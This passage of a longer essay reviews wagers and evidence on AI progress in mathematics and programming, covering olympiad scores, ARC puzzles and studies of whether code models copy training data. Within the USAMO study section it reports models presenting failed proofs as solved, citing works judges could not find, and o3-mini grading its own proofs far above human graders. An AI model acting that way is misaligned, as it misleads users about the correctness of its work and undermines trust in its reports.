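Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, set out the terms on the prediction site Manifold. By March 2030, the best models would have to be able to write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, published in 2025. They would get no detailed mathematical guidance and at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt would be the judge, even though he had $750 at stake. In comments under his name, he said that the ability had to be repeatable, but that a single autonomous proof of something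 like the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was then unproven, should probably count.

Litt's forecasts changed quickly after that. In July 2025, after AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, he asked in a post whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years and needs long-term planning. He added that developers might soon overcome some or all of these obstacles.

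Sixteen months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis together with the company's model Claude. It is tempting to score Litt's remark as a spectacular miss. But he was describing what anyone could see coming in July 2025, and other forecasters did not see it either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the forecasting site Metaculus pointed to about 2035 just before the announcement, and to the 2040s as recently as July 2026. (Many forecasters there rarely update their numbers, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier.)

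By February 2026 Litt had written of the bet, "I now expect to lose", as quoted in *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He conceded in early August, days after OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results from a model called Astra. No AI-written paper had yet appeared in the *Annals*. Litt told Be Giant that what he had bet against "still has not happened", but that he expected it very soon. He therefore conceded on the basis of a forecast, though he was the bet's judge and stood to lose money by conceding.

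Litt explained what he got wrong. In 2025, he said, the models "knew everything", and a person who knew that much would almost certainly have been doing very good mathematics, yet the models were not. Dwarkesh Patel raised the same question. Litt had inferred that the models lacked some abilities needed for such work. He now thinks that developers supplied some of these more easily than he expected, and that others were never needed, because a model's superhuman strengths can make up for what it lacks.

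He had also assumed that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. "That is definitely not true", he said in August. The models' best work covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". He had worried about this case in the Manifold comments, where he could not say how the market should resolve if models wrote great papers in only some parts of number theory. He called the market "an imperfect proxy" for the question he and Besiroglu were really discussing, and planned to favour Besiroglu if the situation was unclear. In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, he suggested that models' mathematical abilities could stay uneven for a long time.

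By then, Litt was more worried about mathematicians than about the models' limits. In August he gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics" at OpenAI's offices. In his worst case, which he considered unlikely, AI produces so much advanced research that nobody has a reason to keep human experts (The Washington Post, *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*, 2026).

### An olympiad gold by 2025

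The olympiad result that prompted Litt's remark had settled an older disagreement. In November 2021, two AI risk researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, each estimated the probability that an AI built before the contest would win gold at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano restated the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance of gold and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any of those years. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as 16%. An existing challenge required developers to release the system publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky considered that requirement a foolish obstacle and forecast only that the ability would exist by the end of 2025.

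They staked reputation instead of money, and measured it in bits. If the event happened, Yudkowsky would gain

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

which means that an observer who had trusted the two equally might now give him twice Christiano's weight. If it did not happen, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. The payoffs differ because an event that both men thought unlikely tells an observer more when it happens than when it doesn't.

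Models reached the gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. The medal alone did not settle the 4% forecast, because a contestant can win gold without solving the hardest problem.

Neither man was a critic of the kind the previous section describes. Christiano had given a gold an 8% chance, and events with that probability happen about one time in twelve. He described the forecast as a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and warned that one set of problems unusually well suited to machines could decide the result. He had also said in advance that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Few of the critics stated in their essays how a particular result would change their views.

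### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus made his own wager on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's. A panel that both men accept will decide, and it may count a task that AI could do with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried. Ten separate specialised systems would not count.

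At 10:1, someone betting only for money would need to be more than 10/11, or about 91%, sure of success to take Brundage's side. Marcus would expect to profit at any lower probability, so readers can infer almost nothing about his beliefs from the odds, and the two added a note warning them not to try. They also pledged to donate the same sums whoever wins, so the result determines only who picks the charities.

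Six of the tasks involve understanding or careful routine work:

- following a new film
- following a new novel
- writing short biographies and obituaries without invented facts
- mastering a new video game within hours
- writing legal briefs that cite only real cases
- translating published proofs into a form that a computer can check

The other four tasks concern novel work: reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, without gluing existing libraries together; writing Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction; writing Oscar-calibre screenplays; and making "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries". Brundage can miss only two of the ten tasks and still win, so models must complete at least two of these four even if they complete all of the first six.

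The panel has not ruled on any of the tasks, but the evidence from 2026 is much better for some than for others. Code looks the most promising. In an August commentary, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz (2026) already called AI "superhumanly capable at cyber and coding". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also a program. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that it has 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers. That is 1,700 times the length in the bet, but Alpöge is an expert, and one correct program does not show that a model reliably writes correct software for people who can't program. The proof is better evidence that a model can put proofs into checkable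 form, although the bet requires success on 20 papers out of 20.

Evidence on books and screenplays is thin. Mowshowitz quotes a remark that AI writes "award-winning short stories", but the bet requires Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction. Those stories are also the nearest thing to evidence for screenplays. The terms require the calibre of a prizewinner, not an actual prize, so the panel will have to judge the writing itself.

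Discovery is the hardest task to score, because the bet requires both importance and "little or no human involvement", and the best results of 2026 each meet only one of these conditions. Few results in mathematics could be more important than the Riemann hypothesis, but the proof doesn't meet the second condition, since Alpöge wrote that he had brought the work to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced" him. The ten problems that Astra solved are better evidence of autonomy. Alpöge gave them to Claude Fable, a model that was already available, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and it solved five within a day. Marcus mocked OpenAI for not having tried an older model first. That is a fair complaint about how OpenAI presented Astra, but Fable's result also means that two companies' models could do this work.

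Mathematicians also doubted that such results shift paradigms. Andreas Thom, whose earlier work underlies one of the ten, told The Washington Post that AI was solving problems "in a very clever way", but that the new concepts came from people engaging with its proof. He said this three months before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved. All four tasks on novel work remain open until the judges rule, and they have wide discretion over what counts as "paradigm-shifting".

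### Who bets, and on what

Very few critics have bet. Chomsky, Chiang, LeCun and Misra attached no stakes to the claims in the previous section. Vitor was a blog commenter, and Marcus later complained that he had never heard of the person Alexander beat. Marcus is the exception among well-known critics, having offered bets to Alexander and Elon Musk. So the settled wagers are weak evidence of how the best-known versions of the objection would have done under agreed terms.

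A bet also needs a deadline, which turns a claim that models can never do something into a claim that they won't do it by a certain date. Litt and Christiano both lost, but they were wrong about how fast models would improve, and neither had said that models would never succeed. If Marcus wins in 2027, that will show only that models could not do enough of the ten tasks in three years, not that they can never write a great novel.

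A bet also requires a disagreement about something specific that will happen soon. Christiano and Yudkowsky held very different views of how AI would develop, but when they looked for other claims to bet on, they could not find a clean disagreement that would resolve in time. Christiano thought the one disagreement they did find revealed little about the reasons behind their views.

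## Olympiad problems and puzzles written after training

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), whose 2025 results settled Christiano and Yudkowsky's forecast, gives school students six new problems every July. The organisers keep the problems secret until the contest, so if a model's training data predates the contest and it solves them without looking anything up, it can do more than repeat solutions it has seen.

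A new problem may still be solvable with known techniques. Olympiad organisers choose problems that a talented teenager can solve in a few hours without university mathematics, and models have trained on thousands of older problems with solutions. A correct proof rules out plain copying, but it doesn't show how far the model needed to go beyond the methods in its training data.

### The 2025 US olympiad

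In the spring of 2025, the best evidence favoured the sceptics. Models already matched top students on the AIME, where only the final number counts. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could also write proofs. They used the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad and began testing within hours of their release. Eleven models tried each problem four times. Four judges with olympiad experience, two per problem, graded each proof out of seven points, for a maximum score of 42.

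| Model | Problem 1 (of 7) | Problem 4 (of 7) | All six (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 7.0 | 5.3 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 4.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 6.3 | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| The other seven | 0.5 to 2.0 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.9 to 2.0 |

Problems 1 and 4 were the easiest, and the models scored almost no points on the rest. The seven weaker models wrote 168 proofs in total, and only one, by xAI's Grok 3, earned full marks.

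The judges sorted the first mistake in each failed proof into four types: a gap or fallacy in the logic, an unproven or false assumption, a wrong strategy from the start (which they called a failure of creativity), and a slip in algebra or arithmetic. Faulty logic was the most common. Models often tried the same wrong strategy in all four attempts, or checked a few small cases and generalized from them without proof. In all four of its attempts at problem 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited works that the judges could not find. The models almost always presented the problem as solved, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

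Petrov and colleagues traced the models' habit of boxing a final answer, even when a problem asked for a proof, to reinforcement learning that had rewarded boxed answers. On problem 5, a model called QwQ correctly found that every even number satisfied the condition, then boxed only the number 2. Rewarding proofs instead is harder, because a program can compare two numbers much more easily than it can grade an argument. When the researchers had o3-mini grade the proofs, it gave its own an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while human judges gave them 0.9.

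The researchers concluded that current models were "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning" and would need substantial advances. This claim was about the models of the time, and it described most of them fairly. Anyone who used it to argue that models could never write such proofs was adding a prediction the researchers had not made.

Problem 1 was new, though easy by olympiad standards. It asks for a proof that, for any k and d, every digit of nᵏ written in base 2n is greater than d once the odd number n is large enough. (For k = 2 the digits are (n − 1)/2 and n, which both grow with n.) Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was available before the problem became public, averaged 6.5 points out of seven with no separate program to search for proofs or pick the best one. This result is a counterexample to a stronger claim LeCun made that same month, that current language models could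 not solve new problems that someone else had specified.

### From silver to a perfect score

Systems that developers had built or adapted for olympiads were already doing better. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together earned 28 points at the IMO, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People translated the problems into formal language, and AlphaProof then searched for proofs in Lean. It took up to three days on some problems, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours. The result was strong evidence about what a model can do with search and a verifier, but it did not affect claims about language models working alone.

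In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI entered models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Both earned 35 of 42 points, enough for gold, as Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. They solved the first five problems and missed the sixth, which asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square bare in every row and column. Leaving the diagonal bare takes 4,048 tiles. A much less obvious arrangement, which uses the fact that 2025 is 45 × 45, takes only 2,112. A sceptic could reasonably point out that the models failed on the problem that most needed an unusual idea, though one problem is weak evidence.

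The following July, models solved all six.

| Year | System | Points (of 42) | Who graded the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Two mathematicians, using IMO rules |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | IMO graders |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Three former IMO medallists |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO's official process |
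| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | IMO's official process |
| 2026 | Four models that Deedy Das tested | 42 | Private test |

RedNote is the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, and dots-note-3.0 is the lightest model in its family. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that companies making official entries received the problems only after the students had finished, had to submit within a set time and could not help their models. Seven of the 666 students had perfect scores.

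Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and announced on LinkedIn that all four had scored 42. These results suggest the ability was already common among leading developers' models. They are weaker evidence about unseen problems than the official entries, because worked solutions were online within days of the contest and a private tester has to make sure a model doesn't find them.

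Models have since been tested again on the US olympiad, and at least one general-purpose model passed the gold-medal line on the 2026 problems. The claim that language models cannot solve unseen olympiad problems is therefore refuted, and the first clear refutation came four months after *Proof or Bluff?* appeared.

### The blackboard problem

The first problem of 2026, which Evan Chen (2026) reproduces in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, gives an idea of what a solver has to find. Confucius has 2026 integers on a blackboard, all greater than 1. In each move he picks two numbers m and n that are both greater than 1, and replaces them with

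gcd(m, n) and lcm(m, n) / gcd(m, n)

where gcd is the greatest common divisor and lcm the least common multiple. He goes on for as long as he can. Contestants had to prove that he always finishes with exactly one number greater than 1, and that his choices make no difference to what that number is.

A board with only 16, 64 and 9 illustrates the puzzle, because two different orders of moves both end at 36. If he starts with 16 and 64, he gets 16 and 4, then 4 and 4, then 4 and 1. Combining the 4 with the 9 gives 1 and 36. If he starts with 64 and 9, he gets 1 and 576. Combining 576 with 16 gives 16 and 36, then 4 and 36, then 4 and 9, and finally 1 and 36.

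The first half of the proof is routine. Each move divides the product of all the numbers on the board by gcd(m, n). If the gcd is greater than 1, the product falls. If the gcd is 1, the product stays the same but one more number becomes 1. Neither kind of move can continue forever, so the moves must end. No move can turn both chosen numbers into 1, so exactly one number greater than 1 remains at the end.

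The second half needs an idea, which is to ignore the numbers and follow the exponents in their prime factorisations. Suppose a prime p appears in m with exponent a and in n with exponent b. After the move, its exponents are

min(a, b) and |a − b|

This is one step of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. The step doesn't change the greatest common divisor of the two exponents, so the greatest common divisor of all the exponents of p on the board stays the same. When Confucius finishes, every number but one is 1 and has exponent 0, so the exponent of p in the last number equals that divisor. In the small example, 16 is 2⁴, 64 is 2⁶ and 9 is 3². The greatest common divisor of 4 and 6 is 2, so the last number is 2² × 3² = 36, whatever order he chooses.

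Every olympiad textbook covers prime factorisation and Euclid's algorithm. The solver's contribution is to recognise Euclid's algorithm in a game with no obvious connection to it. This proof can fairly be called a recombination, as on the remix view, but recombination then includes finding which old ideas fit a problem nobody has seen before, which is much of what people admire in a good contestant.

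A model with the habits that Petrov and colleagues described would do poorly on another 2026 problem in Chen's notes. A sequence starts with any integer greater than 1, and each new term is the smallest larger integer that shares a factor greater than 1 with every earlier term. Starting from 15, it runs 15, 18, 20, 24, 30, 36, 40, 42, and then the same eight numbers repeat with 30 added, then with 60 added, and so on. Contestants had to prove that every such sequence follows a repeating pattern of this kind from its first term. A model that worked out a few examples and asserted that the pattern continues, as many did in 2025, would earn few points.

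### What mathematicians object to

Mathematicians have mostly accepted these scores, but many doubt that contest problems take much originality. Litt pointed out the gap between short contest problems and long research projects, which is a good reason not to treat a gold medal as evidence that a model can do research. But if models can solve even a short new problem, the claim that they only reproduce solutions they have seen is false.

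Contestants also know that a solution exists, that it is fairly short and that it needs no advanced theory. A researcher often doesn't know whether the statement is true. Wolf's complaint about training models to be straight-A students applies here, since somebody else has chosen the question. Still, students also prepare by working through old problems, though far fewer than models do, and nobody concludes that a student who wins gold has copied the proofs.

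Terence Tao, a mathematician who won IMO gold as a child, warned in July 2025 that results depend heavily on the conditions. Students who could spend days on the problems, pool their attempts and hand in only the best one would do much better than the same students under exam rules. So a model's score is hard to compare with a student's unless the developer discloses how much computing it used and how it chose among attempts. This matters less for the remix view, because a proof that a developer picks from a thousand attempts was still not in the training data. LeCun could say, though, that the picking contributed to the result.

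In the US olympiad study, nine of the 44 attempts at the geometry problem were correct, and all nine relied on long algebraic calculation without any geometric insight. Petrov and colleagues worried that such methods rarely work on harder problems and do little for anyone's understanding of the geometry. The nine proofs are therefore limited as evidence about creativity. This objection applies less to the blackboard problem, where the numbers are arbitrary and no finite calculation would settle the question.

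### Chollet's puzzles

Preparation helps with Olympiad problems, so the AI researcher François Chollet designed a test on which it was supposed to be useless. Each of the ARC puzzles he published in 2019 consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after". The solver has to work out the rule that links them and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, such as deleting everything except the largest shape or continuing a pattern behind an obstacle, and the organisers keep some of the puzzles hidden.

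Chollet separates skill from intelligence. Enough practice or training data can produce skill at a task, so a high score on a familiar task is little evidence of intelligence. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) aims to measure how well a system handles new tasks, as opposed to "skill at tasks that can be prepared for in advance". Chollet saw a language model as a huge store of patterns and small procedures from its training data. In his view, a larger store would let the model handle more familiar tasks, but a puzzle with a new rule would require it to put together a new procedure on the spot.

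For years the results fitted this account. GPT-4o solved only about 5% of the puzzles in 2024. But that December OpenAI's o3, which had been trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, solved about 76%. Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop had also launched a public competition, the ARC Prize, where the best score on the hidden puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. ARC Prize admitted that a large fraction of the original tasks were not very useful for measuring general intelligence, and it has since released two harder versions.

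| Version | An early score | Best scores by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 24% (winner of the 2025 competition) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2); 91.25% (winner of the 2026 competition) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.51% (best model at launch) | 100% with a special setup (GPT-6.2 Astra); 81.2% with the standard one (Claude Fable 5.2) |

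The scores of commercial models on the first two versions come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Competition entries have to run offline, so they cannot use those models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams, led by Yi-Chia Chen, passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize in the results of 4 December. One small model trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

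ARC-AGI-3 replaces the pairs of grids with games. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the model receives a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and a list of allowed actions. It isn't told the rules, the goal or even which patches of colour are objects, so it has to experiment. The score compares how many actions the model takes on each level with how many people took on their first try, and 100% means finishing every level of every game in no more actions than people took.

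Models did terribly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol, then the best, scored 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous" for a model that was doing so well elsewhere. OpenAI blamed the test software. According to The Decoder, the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game repeatedly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping the reasoning between moves and having the model summarise older material when it ran out of space. ARC Prize replied that it used a standard setup without company-specific settings so that comparisons would be fair.

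Zeng and colleagues went further without changing the models. Their software had a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program's predictions against what happened, and use the program to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached 99% this way on the public games. However, the researchers could study those games while designing their software, and they reran low-scoring games on the stronger model and kept the better result.

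ARC Prize now tests models on the hidden games in two ways, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With a "provider adapter", its internal reasoning also carries over from one move to the next, and the software condenses long histories. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person, and it invented a shorthand for the rules of each game and the state of play. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% with the adapter.

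The adapter makes a big difference, but it gives the model no information about the games. It is more like letting a person remember their thoughts between moves instead of relying on a notepad. The standard score is better for comparing companies, but the adapter score seems fair for judging whether a model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, since people are allowed to remember too.

If Chollet's argument implied that systems built on language models would keep failing on new puzzles, these scores refute it. A narrower version is still defensible. The early models, which mostly answered straight away, did fail, and the successful ones write and test ideas as they work, which is close to what Chollet said the puzzles required. Some of the improvement may also come from developers' practice on puzzles of this type, which is how The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another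 casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) explains the progress on the second version. Practice is a less convincing explanation for results on the third version, where the model has to discover the hidden rules of each game by playing.

Vakde points out in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept needed to solve the original ARC test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. Even a perfect score therefore requires only a new arrangement of familiar ideas. ARC Prize is preparing a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks meant to require new ideas.

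## Programming contests and the charge that code models copy

Programming contests also set new problems. A contestant reads a description of a task and submits a program, and a server runs it on hidden inputs to check that it gives the right outputs quickly enough. Since 2021, programmers have complained that code models paste programs from their training data or change them only slightly. Contests are a good test of this complaint because their problems are new and their marking is automatic.

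### What the critics expected

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, released an early version of Copilot in June 2021. Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. On 30 June the web developer Bjarnason (2021) wrote in *Research recitation* that Copilot "is indeed a stochastic parrot", borrowing the phrase from Bender and colleagues. If that means Copilot repeats code it has seen, most of its suggestions should match something in its training data.

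In *This copilot is stupid and wants to kill me*, the programmer and lawyer Matthew Butterick expected organisations to forbid AI coding tools because the output might bring other people's copyrighted code into their products. Many companies adopted the tools instead, but his legal concern applies even if the tools copy code only occasionally.

AI developers said similar things about earlier models. In February 2022, DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* described progress in machine problem solving as limited to fairly simple problems, "or else retrieving and copying existing solutions". DeepMind was introducing its own system, so it had a reason to be unflattering about earlier ones. The claim was about what those systems could do at the time, and it implied that they would fail on hard problems they had not seen.

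By 2025 the complaint was more precise. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) wrote in *LiveCodeBench Pro* that models do well on problems a programmer can solve by "stitching together well-known templates", because those templates appear word for word in the training data. They found that models did badly on problems that depend on an insight that "cannot be retrieved from memorized snippets alone". This was also a claim about current models, but it predicts which problems a model that relies on stored templates will miss.

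### Counting copied suggestions

Copilot sometimes copies code from its training data. GitHub (2021) examined 453,780 Python suggestions that Copilot made to nearly 300 employees during an internal trial. An automatic filter flagged suggestions that shared a run of at least 60 "words" with the training data, counting brackets and punctuation marks as words. That is about six identical lines, since an average line of code has about ten words.

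The filter flagged 473 suggestions. Removing near-duplicates left 185, and the investigator then set aside 144 that were long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or the usual way of doing a routine task. That left 41 real recitations, or about one suggestion in 11,000. A developer would have seen one roughly every ten weeks.

All 41 pieces of code appeared in at least ten files in the training data, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. Copilot once suggested starting an empty file with the GNU General Public License, which appeared in its training data more than 700,000 times.

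GitHub was checking its own product, and Bjarnason called an early version of the study "hugely biased". The study's filter also looks for identical sequences, so it could miss a copy with new variable names. GitHub did publish the flagged matches so that others could sort them differently. The count is good evidence that Copilot rarely pasted long passages, but weaker evidence about altered copies.

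### Old problems and new ones

A disguised copy is hard to find by comparing text, but it should still show up in a comparison of old and new problems. In 2023 several researchers noticed that GPT-4 could solve old problems from Codeforces, a website that holds frequent programming contests, and failed newer ones of the same difficulty. The comparison works like this:

1. Find the model's training cutoff, which for GPT-4 was September 2021.
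2. Collect problems from a site that has published the same kind of problem for years, both before and after that date.
3. Match them by difficulty. Codeforces gives each problem a rating based on how contestants of known strength did on it.
4. Give the model each problem in the same form and run its programs on the tests.
5. Compare the success rates before and after the cutoff.

A model that works out each answer from the problem's description should do equally well on problems published before and after its training cutoff, while one that has memorized problems or their solutions should do worse on the later ones. GPT-4's success rate dropped sharply at the cutoff for every level of difficulty and every type of problem.

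The method is imperfect because developers don't always publish a cutoff, so outsiders sometimes have to assume one, and because two problems with the same rating may not be equally hard for a model. But if contest problems were gradually becoming harder for models, the success rate would decline gradually. A sudden drop at the cutoff is strong evidence that much of GPT-4's success on old problems came from memory.

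The Codeforces user cf_chat_gpt tried GPT-4 in live contests, where memory could not help much. In *GPT-4 Rating* (2023), the user reported entering nine rated contests, the first three with older OpenAI models, and submitting the models' code unchanged after an average of four or five tries per problem. Only six programs passed all the tests, and another nine passed the early tests but were too slow. The account's rating peaked at 797, a beginner's level. So the critics were largely right about GPT-4 on contest problems, though pure copying cannot explain even a few correct answers to new problems.

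### AlphaCode's million programs

DeepMind's AlphaCode had done better on new problems a year earlier, relying heavily on search. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, trained it on 715 gigabytes of public code and then on contest problems with solutions. All of the training data was older than the test problems.

AlphaCode solved a problem in stages:

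- **Sampling.** The model wrote up to a million different programs for the problem.
- **Filtering.** Each problem description comes with a few example inputs and their correct outputs. The system ran every program on these examples and threw away the ones that failed, which was nearly all of them.
- **Clustering.** The system ran the remaining programs on further inputs and grouped those that gave the same outputs. As *Competitive Coder* explains, it then picked one program at random from each of the ten largest groups. Programs that behave identically probably use the same method, so submitting two of them would waste an attempt.
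- **Submission.** AlphaCode counted as successful if any of the ten programs passed all the hidden tests.

In one of its problems, someone types a string of letters but may press Backspace in place of any letter, and the program must decide whether a given target string can result. For example, "ababa" can become "ba" but not "bb". AlphaCode wrote a 25-line program that compares the two strings from the end. If the last letters match, it crosses off both. If they don't, it crosses two letters off the typed string, because pressing Backspace skips one letter and deletes the one before it. If every letter of the target has a match, the answer is yes.

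Li and colleagues ran AlphaCode on ten recent Codeforces contests, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average it ranked in the top 54.3%, slightly below the typical entrant. It solved 34.2% of the problems in a separate, unseen set.

AlphaCode's developers also tested whether it had copied from its training data. For each correct solution, they looked for the longest stretch of text that also appeared in that data, and they did the same for correct solutions written by people. The human programs serve as a baseline, because any program shares some standard lines with older ones. The overlaps were about as long in AlphaCode's programs as in the human ones. Those in AlphaCode's programs were mostly routine code for reading the input, not the logic that solved the problem.

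*An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022) compared AlphaCode's programs with human solutions to the same problems. The closest human solution had an average similarity score of 0.56 in C++ and 0.50 in Python, and only four of AlphaCode's programs were identical to a human one. But just 3% or so of the code fragments in C++ and 9% in Python were unique to AlphaCode. The researchers concluded that it did not seem to clone its training data but produced "a mixture of multiple human codes".

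Both findings can be true, because contest programmers also build new programs out of familiar loops and tests. The second study would have needed to count the unique fragments in new human programs too to show that AlphaCode was less original than a person. AlphaCode also could not have solved problems written after its training data ended by copying whole solutions.

Ernest Davis, who had tested GPT-3 with Marcus, called AlphaCode astonishing and its programs "by no means cookie-cutter" in *A short comment on AlphaCode* (2022). He did not accuse the system of copying but objected to the amount of guessing, which he compared to monkeys typing Hamlet. He said that DeepMind had trained its monkeys remarkably well but still needed a lot of them.

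Davis drew two conclusions from this. One was that AlphaCode depended completely on the example inputs and outputs. Without them, he estimated, its success rate would fall by a factor of about 100, while most human contestants would manage with a little more work. The other was that the number of guesses would probably grow exponentially with the length of the program. If a 20-line program takes a million samples, and every further 20 lines multiplies the number by another million, then a 200-line program takes

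(10⁶)¹⁰ = 10⁶⁰

samples, which no computer could ever produce. Davis wrote only that it "might well" take this many, and that nobody could be sure without trying.

Scott Aaronson, in *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, compared such critics to people who meet a talking dog and complain about its grammar. But he shared a colleague's observation, similar to Davis's worry, that the number of samples needed, a million in this case, could grow roughly exponentially with the length of the program. The worry was reasonable for AlphaCode, but whether it applied to code models in general depended on whether later ones would need fewer samples.

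### Templates and insights

By 2025 models could write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reportedly ranked among the top 0.1% of Codeforces users when they could use a search engine and run code. Zheng and colleagues, who were sceptical, collected 584 problems from Codeforces and other leading contests as soon as they appeared, before solutions were online, and gave models one attempt at each without tools.

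| Difficulty | What the rating means | o4-mini-high, the best model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2,000 or below; a world-class contestant needs about 15 minutes | 83.1% | 70.4% | 9.9% |
| Medium | Above 2,000, up to 3,000 | 53.5% | 25.4% | 0% |
| Hard | Above 3,000; beyond more than 99.9% of participants | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the 20 tested models solved a hard problem on its one attempt. Still, the results contradict the claim that code models can only paste old solutions, because a model that only copied would not solve half of the medium problems.

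Medal-winning programmers labelled each problem by what solving it required. Models did best on problems where a contestant mainly needs to know an established technique, such as the fast Fourier transform, and write it correctly. They did worst on problems where the solution depends on an insight, and the program is short once the contestant has it.

In one such problem, Alice and Bob take turns on a row of red and blue cells. Alice paints two neighbouring cells white, at least one of which must be red. Bob does the same, but his pair must include a blue cell. Whoever cannot move loses. If one colour has more cells, its player wins. If the numbers are equal, the result depends only on the lengths of the stretches in which red and blue alternate. A contestant can calculate a value for each short stretch and then notice that, for longer ones, the values repeat every 34 cells, a number that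 no standard template includes. The rest takes about 20 lines of code.

Most models' ratings fell below 1,500 on games and other problems of this type. The medallists compared o3-mini's failed programs with those of people of similar strength and found that the model made more conceptual mistakes, though its coding was relatively good. This is roughly what the template explanation predicts.

The scores have since risen a lot. In tests published in September 2026, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 solved 83.8% of LiveCodeBench Pro problems on the first attempt. That figure combines all levels of difficulty, so it doesn't show how many hard problems the model solved. The 2025 problems were also more than a year old by then, and newer models may have trained on them, a risk that live contests avoid.

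### From second place to first

| Contest | Time allowed | Submissions | Computing used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, July 2025 | 10 hours | Same rules as the human finalists | Not published | OpenAI second |
| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | 5 hours | 20-minute penalty for each wrong attempt at a problem later solved | Not published | OpenAI 12 of 12 problems, Google 10 |
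| AtCoder heuristic final, July 2026 | Two days, with an overnight break | No penalty, but a five-minute wait between submissions | Not published | OpenAI first |
| AtCoder algorithm final, July 2026 | 7 hours | Five-minute penalty for each wrong attempt | Not published | OpenAI first, with all 8,300 points |
| International Olympiad in Informatics, August 2026 | Two sessions of 5 hours | 50 per problem, at most one a minute | Up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 chips | NVIDIA's system 535.4 of 600; best human 498.27 |

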